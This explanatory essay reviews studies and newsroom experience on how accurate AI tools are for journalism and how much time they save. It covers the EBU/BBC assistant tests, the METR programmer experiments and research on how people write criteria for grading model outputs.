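The study has weak points. Each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own material where possible, which may explain why Gemini so often credited a broadcaster without linking to it. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one organisation to 67% at another, probably in part because some journalists graded more strictly than others. The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

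### Ranking the wrong stories first

Reporters who monitor a stream of documents need the important ones at the top. Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, built a program that reads trade articles about AI in journalism, picks out uses of AI that might make a story, and rates each from 1 to 5 for newsworthiness. Its instructions describe four criteria: timeliness, impact, controversy and general appeal. To test it, three of the researchers drew 75 possible stories from 20 articles and rated them. They then gave the same articles and instructions to five OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini.

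The models were mostly good at finding the items. The best, o3, found 72 of the 75 and raised seven false alarms. The best model at rating them, o4-mini, came within one point of the average human rating 92% of the time but matched it exactly only 46% of the time. The other four did worse on both measures.

Coming within one point is fairly easy on a five-point scale. A program that gave every item a 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4. The published error figures imply that the average human ratings in this test varied little from item to item, with a standard deviation of about two-thirds of a point, so a program that gave every item the same middling score would usually have been within one point too.

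The researchers also calculated R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from giving every item the average rating. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. All five models scored below 0, so guessing the average every time would have been more accurate. The models' ratings correlated somewhat with the human ones (0.23 to 0.52) but were too high overall. Such ratings can still help someone who only wants a rough sorting.

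A one-point error also matters more at some places on the scale than at others. The researchers treated a rating of 4 or more as high. If the tool gives a 3 to a story the editor would have given a 4, the rating passes the within-one-point test, but the story drops off the list.

In a one-week trial, the program used o3 to process 89 new articles and found 274 possible stories. One of the researchers, who reports on this subject, rated a random sample of 20. The average ratings were close, at 3.27 from the program and 3.47 from the reporter, but individual ratings matched only 26.7% of the time and came within one point 46.7% of the time. Similar averages can hide this kind of disagreement. If an editor rates two stories 5 and 1, and the program rates them 1 and 5, both average 3 even though the program ranked the stories in the wrong order.

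In the trial, the program overrated vague items such as "AI-driven investigative tools", which the reporter wanted much more detail on before considering a story. It underrated items that had a real effect on newsrooms but were less technically novel. A reporter working down the list would have seen speculative ideas first and might have stopped before reaching the usable ones. The reporter agreed with half of the program's ratings of 4 or more, and the program missed half of the items that the reporter rated that highly.

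These patterns come from 20 items and one reporter. The three people who rated the original 75 items did not agree much. Hagar and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and got values from 0.03 to 0.29. An average of such different ratings may not match any editor's opinion, so a model that differed from it did not necessarily judge the items badly. The program was still of some use, since it found three strong stories that were new to the reporter and cost about 15 cents a day.

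### What a summary leaves out

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because there is nothing on the page to check. For CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), the investigative reporter Hilke Schellmann and her team had ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Perplexity Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise local government meetings in Clayton County (Georgia), Cleveland and Long Beach (New York). They used three prompts for short summaries (about 200 words) and three for long ones (about 500), and ran each prompt five times. Team members also wrote summaries for comparison.

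All of the tools except Gemini wrote better short summaries than people did, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. The plainest instruction, which asked for a short summary, gave the highest accuracy overall. The tools' long summaries contained only about half of the facts in the human ones, and more hallucinations than the short summaries did. Yet ChatGPT-4o, the best of the four tools, got fewer than 1% of its facts wrong, so a fact-checker who looked only at what its summaries contained would have found little to correct.

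Suppose a council passes its budget, agrees to resurface a road and gives a contract to the mayor's brother. A summary that covers only the budget and the road is accurate, but a reporter who relies on it instead of reading the transcript has no reason to look for the contract.

Schellmann treats the human summaries as the standard and does not sort the missing facts by importance, so some may have been details a reporter could do without. People also spent three to four hours on each long summary, while the tools took about a minute, so an AI summary with half the facts may still be useful as background. CJR recommends using the long AI summaries for background but not for publication.

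The team also tested five tools that find scientific papers: Elicit, Semantic Scholar, ResearchRabbit, Inciteful and Consensus. They gave each tool four award-winning papers, asked for related research, and compared the results with the papers' reference lists, which had 31 to 79 entries. Most of the tools found less than 6% of the listed papers, and often none. Semantic Scholar had the best single result, finding about half of the listed papers in one of the four tests.

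Scoring a tool against the scientists' own reference lists can penalize it for finding good research they did not cite. The head of Consensus, Eric Olson, replied that his company would not expect to outperform the scientists behind award-winning papers. But the tools' lists also barely overlapped with each other, and most tools gave different results when the team tried again a few days later. Science reporters often want to know who disputes a finding. If a search turns up no critics, a reporter cannot tell whether there are none or whether the tool missed them.

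Measurement is still worthwhile. Many reporters choose tools by what Cynthia Tu, a data reporter, calls "vibe checks", playing with a tool to see whether it feels useful. These checks can miss omissions, because a long summary with half the facts missing reads as smoothly as a complete one. Schellmann says her team would not have reached its conclusions through vibe checks.

### How newer models do

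None of the percentages above describes a current product. Companies have since replaced the models in the TikTok, news-discovery and CJR tests, and the assistants that the EBU and BBC graded in May and June 2025 have also changed. ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity did not disclose their models.

The EBU and BBC compared the BBC answers with those from a similar test the BBC had run in December 2024. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Opinion presented as fact fell from 12% to 3%, and missing context from 22% to 13%. Accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, with no improvement for ChatGPT or Perplexity. The earlier test used paid versions of several assistants and the later one used free versions, so the actual improvement may have been greater.

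In its press release, the EBU (2025) called independent monitoring essential and said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 figures. Other organisations have run newer tests, but they used their own questions and graders, so their results can't be used to extend the BBC's trend.

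The largest of these studies, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, graded 12,542 answers from four chatbots on accuracy, neutrality and source quality. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for xAI's Grok. These wide gaps suggest that the chatbots with the most errors have a lot of room to improve.

Here too, the most accurate tool did not have the best sources. Claude had the highest average score for source quality, although more than four in ten of its answers contained an error. ChatGPT made the fewest errors, but 51% of its answers on foreign policy cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state. An editor on a foreign desk might reasonably worry more about those citations than about Claude's error rate. Forum AI graded the answers with AI models that it had adjusted until they agreed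 with its experts 86% of the time, so the exact percentages depend partly on how well those models judge.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But the staff also found faults that would be familiar to the broadcasters. Chatbots gave old figures as current, credited sources inconsistently, and described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

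Chatbots now seem to be good at recognising propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. The chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and outperformed search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The testers put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). In one, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had actually shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood.

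### Would better models close the gap?

A developer could reasonably reply that most of these failures are temporary. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot in May 2025 who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Editors would not accept this error, and better models should stop making it. The same is true of invented quotations, outdated laws and facts left out of a summary that had room for them.

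Dropped attribution probably belongs with these errors. Journalists broadly agree that readers should know who made a claim, so developers have a clear target. The fall from 12% to 3% in the BBC's tests suggests they can reach it. The design of the tool may matter as much as the model. NotebookLM's citations may well explain its lower error rate in the TikTok test, but the tools differed in too many ways for Hagar and colleagues to be sure.

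A newer model isn't always better at a particular job. GPT-5, the newest of the five models in the news-discovery test, had the lowest F1 for picking out possible stories, slightly below GPT-4o. It raised 24 false alarms, compared with seven for o3. The researchers gave all five models the same instructions, and different wording might have suited GPT-5 better. A newsroom that upgrades its model needs to repeat its own test.

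In the archive of 1,000 documents, a perfect tool would flag the 20 newsworthy ones and nothing else. It would have perfect accuracy, precision and recall, and the reporter would no longer have to weigh misses against false alarms. But this requires everyone to agree on which 20 documents are newsworthy. The three people who rated stories for the news-discovery study agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, so a model that predicted one person's ratings perfectly would have done badly on the others'.

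Summaries of a council meeting raise the same difficulty. A business paper may want the summary to focus on a contract, while a neighbourhood website may want it to focus on a road closure, and neither choice is wrong.

Perhaps a capable enough model could learn what each editor wants by asking or by studying past decisions. That might have fixed the upside-down list in the news-discovery trial, where the instructions described news in general and the reporter wanted concrete detail. None of these studies tested such a model. Even if it worked, it would be carrying out an editor's choices, and some past choices should not be repeated. If a newspaper has ignored the poorer half of its city for years, a model trained on its decisions will learn to do the same, and it is up to the editors whether to continue.

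A newsroom can find out fairly easily which kind of problem it has by showing the disputed outputs to several editors separately. If they all reject an output for the same reason, the developer has an error to fix, perhaps with a better model. If they disagree, the newsroom has to decide whose judgement the tool should follow.

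## Why can a fast tool fail to save time?

Developers' speed figures stop when the tool has finished its answer, but the journalist's job continues until the text is fit to publish. A newsroom deciding whether a tool is worth having therefore needs a longer sum:

time saved = manual time − (running time + checking time + chance of repair × repair time)

Suppose a reporter takes 20 minutes to write up a council meeting by hand. A tool drafts the report in half a minute, but she then needs 12 minutes to check it against the recording, and three times in ten she finds an error that takes 15 minutes to fix. Fixes average 4.5 minutes per report, so the job takes 17 minutes on average with the tool, only three minutes less than by hand.

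A developer who halves the tool's running time saves her another 15 seconds. If the developer instead links each claim to the moment in the recording it came from, and the links cut checking to five minutes, her total saving rises to 10 minutes. A model that never made a mistake would save her only 7.5 minutes if she still spent 12 minutes checking, and she would have to check until she had good reason to trust it.

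The time saved also varies widely around the average. She finishes 7.5 minutes early if the report needs no repairs and 7.5 minutes late if it does. Close to a deadline, she may prefer the 20 minutes she can count on. If half the reports needed repairs, the tool would save no time on average.

The formula also leaves out the time spent learning to use the tool. Users make up an hour of training after 20 reports if the tool saves three minutes on each, or after six if it saves 10.

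### Who can check cheaply?

Christoph Trattner, who runs a media technology research centre at the University of Bergen, asked three Norwegian news organisations what human checking costs them. None of them had measured it, he writes in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026). Two of the three help fund his centre, and he is preparing a grant application with the other.

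The most useful estimate came from the regional daily *Bergens Tidende*, where reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day and AI writes a short version of the finished story. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. The newspaper's development editor thinks a reporter needs a few seconds to a couple of minutes to check the AI version, and an editor needs another minute or two. He guesses that one in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses what the reporter considers the main point.

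At the midpoint of each range, the tool saves about a minute and a half per story, or three minutes if an editor would have read a hand-written version anyway. If every story gets a short version, the whole paper saves between 20 minutes and an hour a day, minus the time spent on fixes. At the slow end of the estimates, the tool could save no time.

The check is quick because the reporter has just written the story and knows what the summary should contain. Trattner contrasts this with two surveys of office workers. In one, rework took up nearly 40% of the time that AI had saved. In the other, each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. In an office, the person checking often did not do the original work and first has to find out what a right answer would look like. But the surveys rely on self-reports about longer documents, so who does the checking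 may explain only part of the difference.

Some other newsrooms also have people who know the material check the AI's work. *The Independent* publishes AI-written summaries in its Bulletin service, and its chief executive told The Publisher Newsletter that the team behind the longer article checks each one. At a Cleveland newsroom where AI turns reporters' material into articles, an editor and the reporter who supplied the facts both check the result. The newsroom told Columbia Journalism Review that quotations were what the AI was most likely to get wrong, and that no errors had been published.

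Adding people to check an AI's output can also create more work. NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, joined other European media and researchers in using satellite images and AI to map the loss of nature. Anne Linn Kumano-Ensby, a project leader, said that the people checking the AI introduced too much "noise", which the team then had to clean up. In *Advarer mot enkel KI-kontroll i gravejournalistikk* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026), she argues that journalists have to understand the methods and cannot leave the choices to researchers.

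At Norway's largest newspaper, *VG*, AI suggests headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles every day. A second model checks the suggestions first, and a journalist then checks each one it lets through. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six attempts across the newsrooms that use the system. The rejection rate alone doesn't show how many of those attempts were faulty, but the idea is sensible because computer time is cheaper than a journalist's. In the council example, a second model might double the running time to a minute but cut the chance of repair from 30% to 20%, so the tool would save the reporter four minutes instead of three.

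### Errors that get past the checker

These calculations assume that the checker finds every fault. If the council reporter misses half of them, she makes half as many repairs and her average saving rises from 3 minutes to 5.25, but 15% of her reports go out with a fault. A newsroom that measured only time would wrongly count this as an improvement.

Experienced journalists can miss errors a model introduces, as Wang, Lua and colleagues found in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025). They gave two professional television journalists a tool that turns a web article into a script for a short social media video, in which the journalist acts out the characters. Each journalist made three videos over four weeks. A researcher acting as editor reviewed the first cuts and classed each fault as major if it required reshooting the whole video, or minor if it required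 reshooting only part.

The editor found six major faults and eight minor ones. The AI had introduced four of the major faults and five of the minor ones, and the journalists had filmed them all. When the editor asked whether one line, "How about I come and start training my own railings?", was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The journalists had edited about half of each script, so they were not simply accepting the tool's output, and they had to speak the lines on camera.

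Most of the faults were problems such as empty dialogue, too few facts and confusing character names, rather than false statements, so a fact-checker might well pass them. The journalists knew news but were new to this kind of video, and they seem to have treated the AI as the expert. In a longer part of the study, with five student journalists, the AI introduced 11 of 15 major faults and 15 of 19 minor ones. The most common major fault was a tone so cheerful that it clashed with serious subjects and made lighter stories feel like advertisements.

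Two journalists and six videos are too few to give a reliable rate of missed errors, and the counts leave out faults the journalists had already removed from the scripts. Both journalists also learned quickly, and after coaching from the editor, neither needed any changes to their third video. Deleting an odd line from a script takes seconds, but replacing it after filming takes far longer, so a newsroom using such a tool should have the editor check the script before filming.

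Invented quotations can be harder to spot than odd phrases. *Fjell-Ljom*, a small newspaper in the Norwegian town of Røros, began using AI in its daily work in January 2026 and has since tried it on hundreds of items. Several times, a model asked to summarise meeting minutes returned quotations, although the minutes contained none. The content of these quotations was not directly wrong, but nobody had said the words. According to Vold's *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (2026), the problem shrank when the newspaper added a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer. An ordinary text search could do much of that job, since a real quotation should appear word for word in the source. The newspaper's editors prefer fixed rules to generative AI wherever rules are enough.

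### What it means for a tool to fit the work

When journalists complain that a tool doesn't fit their workflow, they may just mean that it is outside the system they work in. At NRK, a journalist who wants an AI summary copies the article's address into a separate system before publishing and pastes the result back, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Norway’s public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences*. This takes little time, but journalists have to remember to do it, and NRK also tells them to review the summary line by line. The British publisher dmg media wants to move its AI features into the system its journalists already use. Its social media teams make more than 300 items a day with one tool, according to WAN-IFRA's *How dmg media is building an AI foundational layer for the newsroom* (2026). Editors still review these items before posting, which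 at a minute each would take more than five hours a day.

A tool used before reporting starts may need less extra checking. The Norwegian newspaper *iTromsø* uses one to rank more than 12,000 municipal documents a month, according to the newsletter News Machines. A reporter who follows up a suggestion would normally read the document and call people anyway, and is likely to discover if the suggestion was bad, but the documents at the bottom of the list don't get this check.

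A tool also has to work with the material a newsroom has. The Beacon, a nonprofit newsroom in Kansas City, wanted AI to search public meetings for story ideas, mainly at the Kansas and Missouri statehouses. States and committees used different livestream platforms, which made it hard for the AI to extract the information, so the team had to change its plan. The team found other uses for AI, including sorting through more than 1,000 reader feedback forms, according to Newspack's *What The Beacon learned after a year of testing AI*. A benchmark that supplied clean transcripts would not have revealed the problem with the livestreams.

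Checking is much quicker when the reporter can trace a claim to its source. The Howard Center's *I onboarded a team of journalists to Claude Cowork* describes a test by a journalism professor at Arizona State University. She asked two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, to work out how much of their revenue Arizona's 20 largest nonprofits spent on executive pay and on programmes, with links to all sources. In minutes, both built spreadsheets that she says would have taken her hours. Cowork linked to the specific tax filings, but Codex linked to a spreadsheet with tens of thousands of rows, so its figures would have taken longer to verify even if they had matched Cowork's. This was a single test by an enthusiastic Cowork user, but the difference in the links doesn't depend on her opinion of the tools.

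The same professor had spent an hour teaching seven colleagues to use Cowork. Setup took most of them more than half of that time. A few weeks later, one was using it for several jobs in a morning, while several others apparently hadn't opened it since. Those who stopped had spent working time on the training and saved none, whatever else they learned from it.

Finally, someone has to answer for mistakes. At *Bergens Tidende*, the reporter is responsible for checking the short version before the editor sees it. *Fjell-Ljom*'s editors found that errors arose where the task was unclear, the model lacked context, or nobody had decided when a person must check. A person now makes the final decision whenever a task needs journalistic judgement or an error could do serious harm. The paper also runs its models on its own machine, although local models are not always as strong. The models change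 only when the newsroom replaces them, so what the staff have learned about how a model behaves stays useful for longer. The editors admit that they still have no standard tests to rerun after a change.

### What newsrooms say they gain

In August 2025, Davis (2025), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, wrote that many newsrooms still found AI's benefits too small to justify the costs, given the tools' limitations and the oversight they needed. Models have improved since, and some publishers now report large gains.

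The boldest claim comes from Christian Broughton, chief executive of *The Independent*. He said at a London event that editors who make full use of the publication's in-house AI tools are "six times more economically productive" than those who don't, according to Ponsford's *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis* (2026) in Press Gazette. The word "economically" suggests that he was measuring money, perhaps revenue per editor. Abu-Fadel's *Independent says editors using AI newsroom tools are six times more productive* (2026) points out that Press Gazette gave no method for the figure.

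The sixfold figure is unlikely to measure time saved. For an editor to do six times as much through faster work alone, the tools would have to cut the time for all of her tasks, including checking, by five-sixths. Revenue is easier to multiply, because an editor who publishes a dozen AI-written summaries could bring in far more advertising than a colleague who spends the day on an investigation, even if she is no quicker at any particular task. The editors who use the tools most may also have been more productive to begin with, or may cover subjects that attract more readers. AI accounted for 7% of *The Independent*'s £55 million revenue in 2025, but another newsroom can't infer from that how much time the tools would save it.

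According to figures from *Fortune*, its journalist Nick Lichtenberg has written more than 600 AI-assisted stories, and in six months produced more than any colleague did in a year. Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?* reports that AI-assisted stories brought in nearly 20% of the magazine's web traffic in the second half of 2025. This is good evidence that AI can help one person publish a lot more, but the figures don't include how long he and his editors spent on each story or how many stories they had to correct.

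Some gains don't involve saving time. The British publisher Reach has a tool that found a story on page 33 of a 35-page planning document, where one line mentioned that a café would disappear when a mill was demolished. Without the tool, a busy reporter might never have read that far. But the woman who runs the café learned about the plan when she saw the story on Facebook, which suggests that nobody had spoken to her first. Calling her would have used up some of the time saved, but it would probably have improved the story.

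The Beacon measured newsletter sign-ups, a result closer to what it wanted. It built a chatbot to draft sign-up prompts for particular stories, and 1% to 2% of readers signed up, well above the rate for its earlier prompts. The team used the new prompts on stories that were already popular, which may explain part of the increase.

### Feeling faster and working faster

We have to turn to software for a proper experiment. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The programmers reported how long they spent, including any time on changes a reviewer asked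 for, so the study came close to timing work that they could stand behind.

They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. For a task that would take two hours without AI, that means they expected to spend 91 minutes, thought afterwards that they had spent 96, and actually spent 143.

The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Screen recordings showed that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. In the two-hour example, that is roughly 13 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and six of waiting, so a tool twice as fast would have saved about three minutes.

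The programmers also knew their projects well enough to work quickly without help, so it was hard for AI to make them faster. At *Bergens Tidende*, knowing the story makes the tool more worthwhile, because the reporter can compare a short summary with a text she has just finished. The programmers, by contrast, had to judge new code against projects that averaged more than a million lines. Some said that AI made the work take less effort, which is a real benefit but one that people may easily mistake for speed.

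METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first study, and AI now cut their time by an estimated 18%. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was 4%. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. For the returning group, the range runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

In its follow-up, METR (2026) calls the new data unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger than measured. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting a task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Some ran AI agents in the background while doing something else,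 and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

A milder form of the same problem may have affected the first experiment. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, and METR believes programmers now work faster with AI than they did then. But the first experiment showed that people can misjudge a tool's effect by about 40 percentage points after weeks of using it, which should make newsrooms cautious about estimates like those from *Bergens Tidende*.

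Even a correct estimate of speed can exaggerate a tool's value. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One reason may be that people use AI for less important tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a minor interactive dashboard. The researchers suspect that many respondents overstated the gain in value too. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven METR staff members finished AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, and treated this range as an upper limit on the real benefit. None of these figures measures whether the code is good enough to merge into a project.

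A newsroom could borrow the design of METR's experiments. Reporters would list their routine council reports in advance, and a coin toss would decide which ones they could write with the tool. The newsroom would time the work on each report until an editor approved the text. The editor would also have to count the errors found after publication, because a reporter who checks less carefully will finish sooner.

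## How do professionals come to state what good work is?

Such an experiment only works if the editor approves every report by the same standard, and a developer who wants to improve the tool has to know that standard. The editor can usually list some criteria when asked, but the list is likely to be short and general, because much of her judgement is tacit, meaning that she uses it every day without having put it into words. If a summary of a council meeting opens with the approval of the minutes and mentions a school closure in the last line, she will see the problem immediately, though she probably wouldn't have listed "don't leave the school until last" beforehand.

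Some faults are also hard to foresee. Editors' codes and style guides cover many of the mistakes that reporters make, but a language model can make mistakes that a trained reporter rarely would. The most common major fault in the student journalists' AI-assisted videos was a cheerful tone on serious subjects, which few editors would think to forbid before hearing it. A prototype can help editors notice such faults because it produces examples, while a glossary of agreed terms doesn't help with a fault that nobody has thought of.

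### Criteria that change during grading

Developers have the same trouble when they write down their own standards. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this problem *criteria drift*, because people change their grading criteria as they look at more outputs. They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a program that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's answers. A model suggests criteria, and the developer edits them and marks a sample of answers as good or bad. EvalGen then picks the checks that agree best with those marks. Some checks are ordinary code, such as a word count, and others are *model judges*, language models that grade another model's outputs.

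Nine developers who had built products on language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers gave them a model's answers for 100 tweets. The model had been asked to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each tweet, describe each entity in a sentence, and leave out hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two developers began by failing any answer that listed an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. The rule against hashtags was ambiguous. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one developer wanted the answer to leave Nike out, while another wanted Nike included without the symbol.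 "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said a participant puzzling over the same case.

People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also discover their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before looking at outputs. One participant told them, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first". Asked how well the final checks matched their own grades, the nine participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. Participants gave low ratings mainly because they were still unsure of their criteria.

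Criteria drift can make a comparison between two versions of a tool misleading. Suppose an editor passes 14 of 20 summaries on Monday. While reading them, she notices that several give the size of a budget without saying whether it has gone up, so she starts to require a comparison with last year. On Thursday, the developer brings 20 summaries from a new version and she passes 12, so the tool seems to have got worse. But if she applied her new criterion to Monday's summaries, she might pass only nine. Teachers face the same problem when grading. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers often revise their *rubrics*, or written lists of grading criteria, when they see which errors are common, and then regrade the earlier work.

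One participant in the study did the opposite, and twice marked an answer as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad. That keeps the marks comparable, but they no longer record what the person thinks.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants' criteria would have settled with another hour or two, because people were adapting them to the particular answers in front of them, and a new model would give them new answers to adapt to. They compare this to a court, where judges keep meeting cases that lawmakers did not foresee. But their evidence comes from short sessions in which nine developers graded answers to a sample task that the researchers supplied, not work that the developers were responsible for. An editor with 20 years of experience has already read a lot of bad copy, and may have fewer criteria left to discover.

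A later study, *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result but does not answer this objection, because it also tested people who build AI systems. In it, 15 machine-learning practitioners each refined criteria for a model judge on six tasks. They made criteria more specific or more general, and sometimes changed their own verdicts instead. The researchers recommend showing people examples from varied contexts, because people may otherwise write criteria too specific to the task at hand.

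### What experts, lay users and models ask for

Better evidence about professionals comes from Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each person read three requests to a chatbot, such as one for advice on a breakfast cereal, and spent about ten minutes on each request writing criteria for a good answer. Then they read three answers from different models and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria or adding new ones. The researchers also had five language models write criteria at both stages.

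Experts could write criteria in advance. For the cereal request, one dietitian wanted recommended cereals to contain less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values of fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A model's criterion required a detailed assessment of the added sugars but set no limit. Other requests showed a similar pattern. Experts drew on knowledge that was not in the request, lay users cared about whether they could follow and use the answer, and the models' criteria mostly restated the request.

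The experts had much more to say after reading the answers. The dietitians wrote or revised an average of 4.2 criteria each about whether the answer was understandable, though they had written none on that subject beforehand. They also corrected specific faults. One objected to an answer that called a cereal "likely high" in sugar when it was simply high.

The experts' criteria sometimes contradicted the models'. When a student was stuck on an equation, a teacher wanted the chatbot to stop after the first step so that the student could try the next one. One model's criterion required the answer to break down all of the next steps, so the teacher's preferred answer would be incomplete by that criterion.

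The researchers tested models from 2024 with deliberately simple instructions, so newer models with better instructions may write more specific criteria. But a developer who asks a model for criteria because no expert is available has nobody to notice when those criteria conflict with good teaching.

### Learning, or copying the example?

Szymanski and colleagues question whether all of these changes are improvements. In machine learning, *overfitting* means that a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. People may do something similar with criteria. After reading the answers, the experts, lay users and models all tended to write criteria about features the answers already had. For example, when an answer began by saying whether the product was a good choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should do this. The criterion might describe good practice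 in general or only a feature of that answer.

It can be hard to tell whether a new criterion states a general professional standard or only corrects the answer that prompted it. After an answer about weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a criterion that answers should include neither. The criterion draws on real expertise and would catch the same mistake in future, but an answer that recommended some other unsuitable diet would pass because the criterion names only those two.

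The study did not test which of the revised criteria would work on new answers. A newsroom could find out by holding some examples back, the usual precaution against overfitting. Its editors would write criteria from 20 summaries and apply them to another 20. If summaries that meet all the criteria still strike the editors as bad, the criteria are incomplete. If summaries the editors would gladly publish fail, some of the criteria probably describe only the first batch rather than good work in general.

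Copying the example is a bigger risk when a model writes the criteria. Experts and lay users added criteria about things that were missing or wrong, but the models' criteria described what was already there. If an answer contains a mistake, a model could make that mistake part of the standard.

Szymanski and colleagues propose that experts, lay users and models contribute to the criteria at different stages. Experts would write criteria before seeing any answers and, if there is money for it, return later to look for omissions and mistakes. Lay users would contribute during ordinary usability tests, and models would draft routine checks from the request alone. Nobody has yet tested this plan, and the researchers did not examine whether experts' criteria lead to more reliable grades.

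The plan is reasonably compatible with the finding by Shankar and colleagues that people have to see outputs first. Experts can write down a good part of what they know in advance, especially the facts and rules of their field, and they discover the rest by reading. An editor could write her list first, keep a copy, and then revise it against examples. She could then compare the two versions to see which criteria the examples had suggested, and ask whether she really holds them.

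### Twelve weeks with a teaching chatbot

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team with limited time and money kept changing its plans. The three-person team, at an American university, was building InstructAI, a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The experts were consultants from the university's teaching centre, who give this kind of advice in person. A researcher spent 12 weeks inside the team in the summer of 2025 and observed about 71 hours of its work.

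The developers first wanted recordings of real consultations, both to train the chatbot and to judge its answers against. They gave this up when they learned that recording might change the conversations, deter lecturers, and damage the trust the service depends on, since lecturers sometimes came with problems that could harm their careers. They then staged some consultations but could recruit only four participants. The transcripts were full of hesitations and short replies that took a lot of work to clean up, and the conversations did not sound like someone typing to a chatbot.

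The team then built a simulator in which a chatbot played a lecturer with a problem and an expert typed advice. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour and working whenever they liked, produced more than 130 dialogues. That was enough for testing but not for training, so the developers had a model generate 1,000 synthetic dialogues in the style of the real ones. They had no time to check these directly, so they looked only at how the chatbot performed after training on them.

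The developers first drafted the grading criteria from advice they found online. They could see the draft was too generic, and the project manager guessed that expert help would raise its quality from six out of ten to nine. They held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the chatbot's answers with a model judge's scores, and then tried the chatbot themselves.

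Some of the experts found it hard to keep track of what they were supposed to be judging. They were there to improve the criteria the model judge used to grade the chatbot, but they kept saying what they wanted from the chatbot instead. They noticed where they disagreed with the judge's scores, but they couldn't change a criterion and immediately see the new score, so they mostly made small edits to the wording. One expert suggested showing updated scores immediately in future sessions, and another wanted to see the criteria beforehand to have time to relate them to their own work.

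The workshops still look like a good use of time. Three sessions, each with two experts for an hour and a half, took nine hours of paid expert time and made the criteria more descriptive. But the sessions were too short for the cycle of grading and revising that Shankar and colleagues describe.

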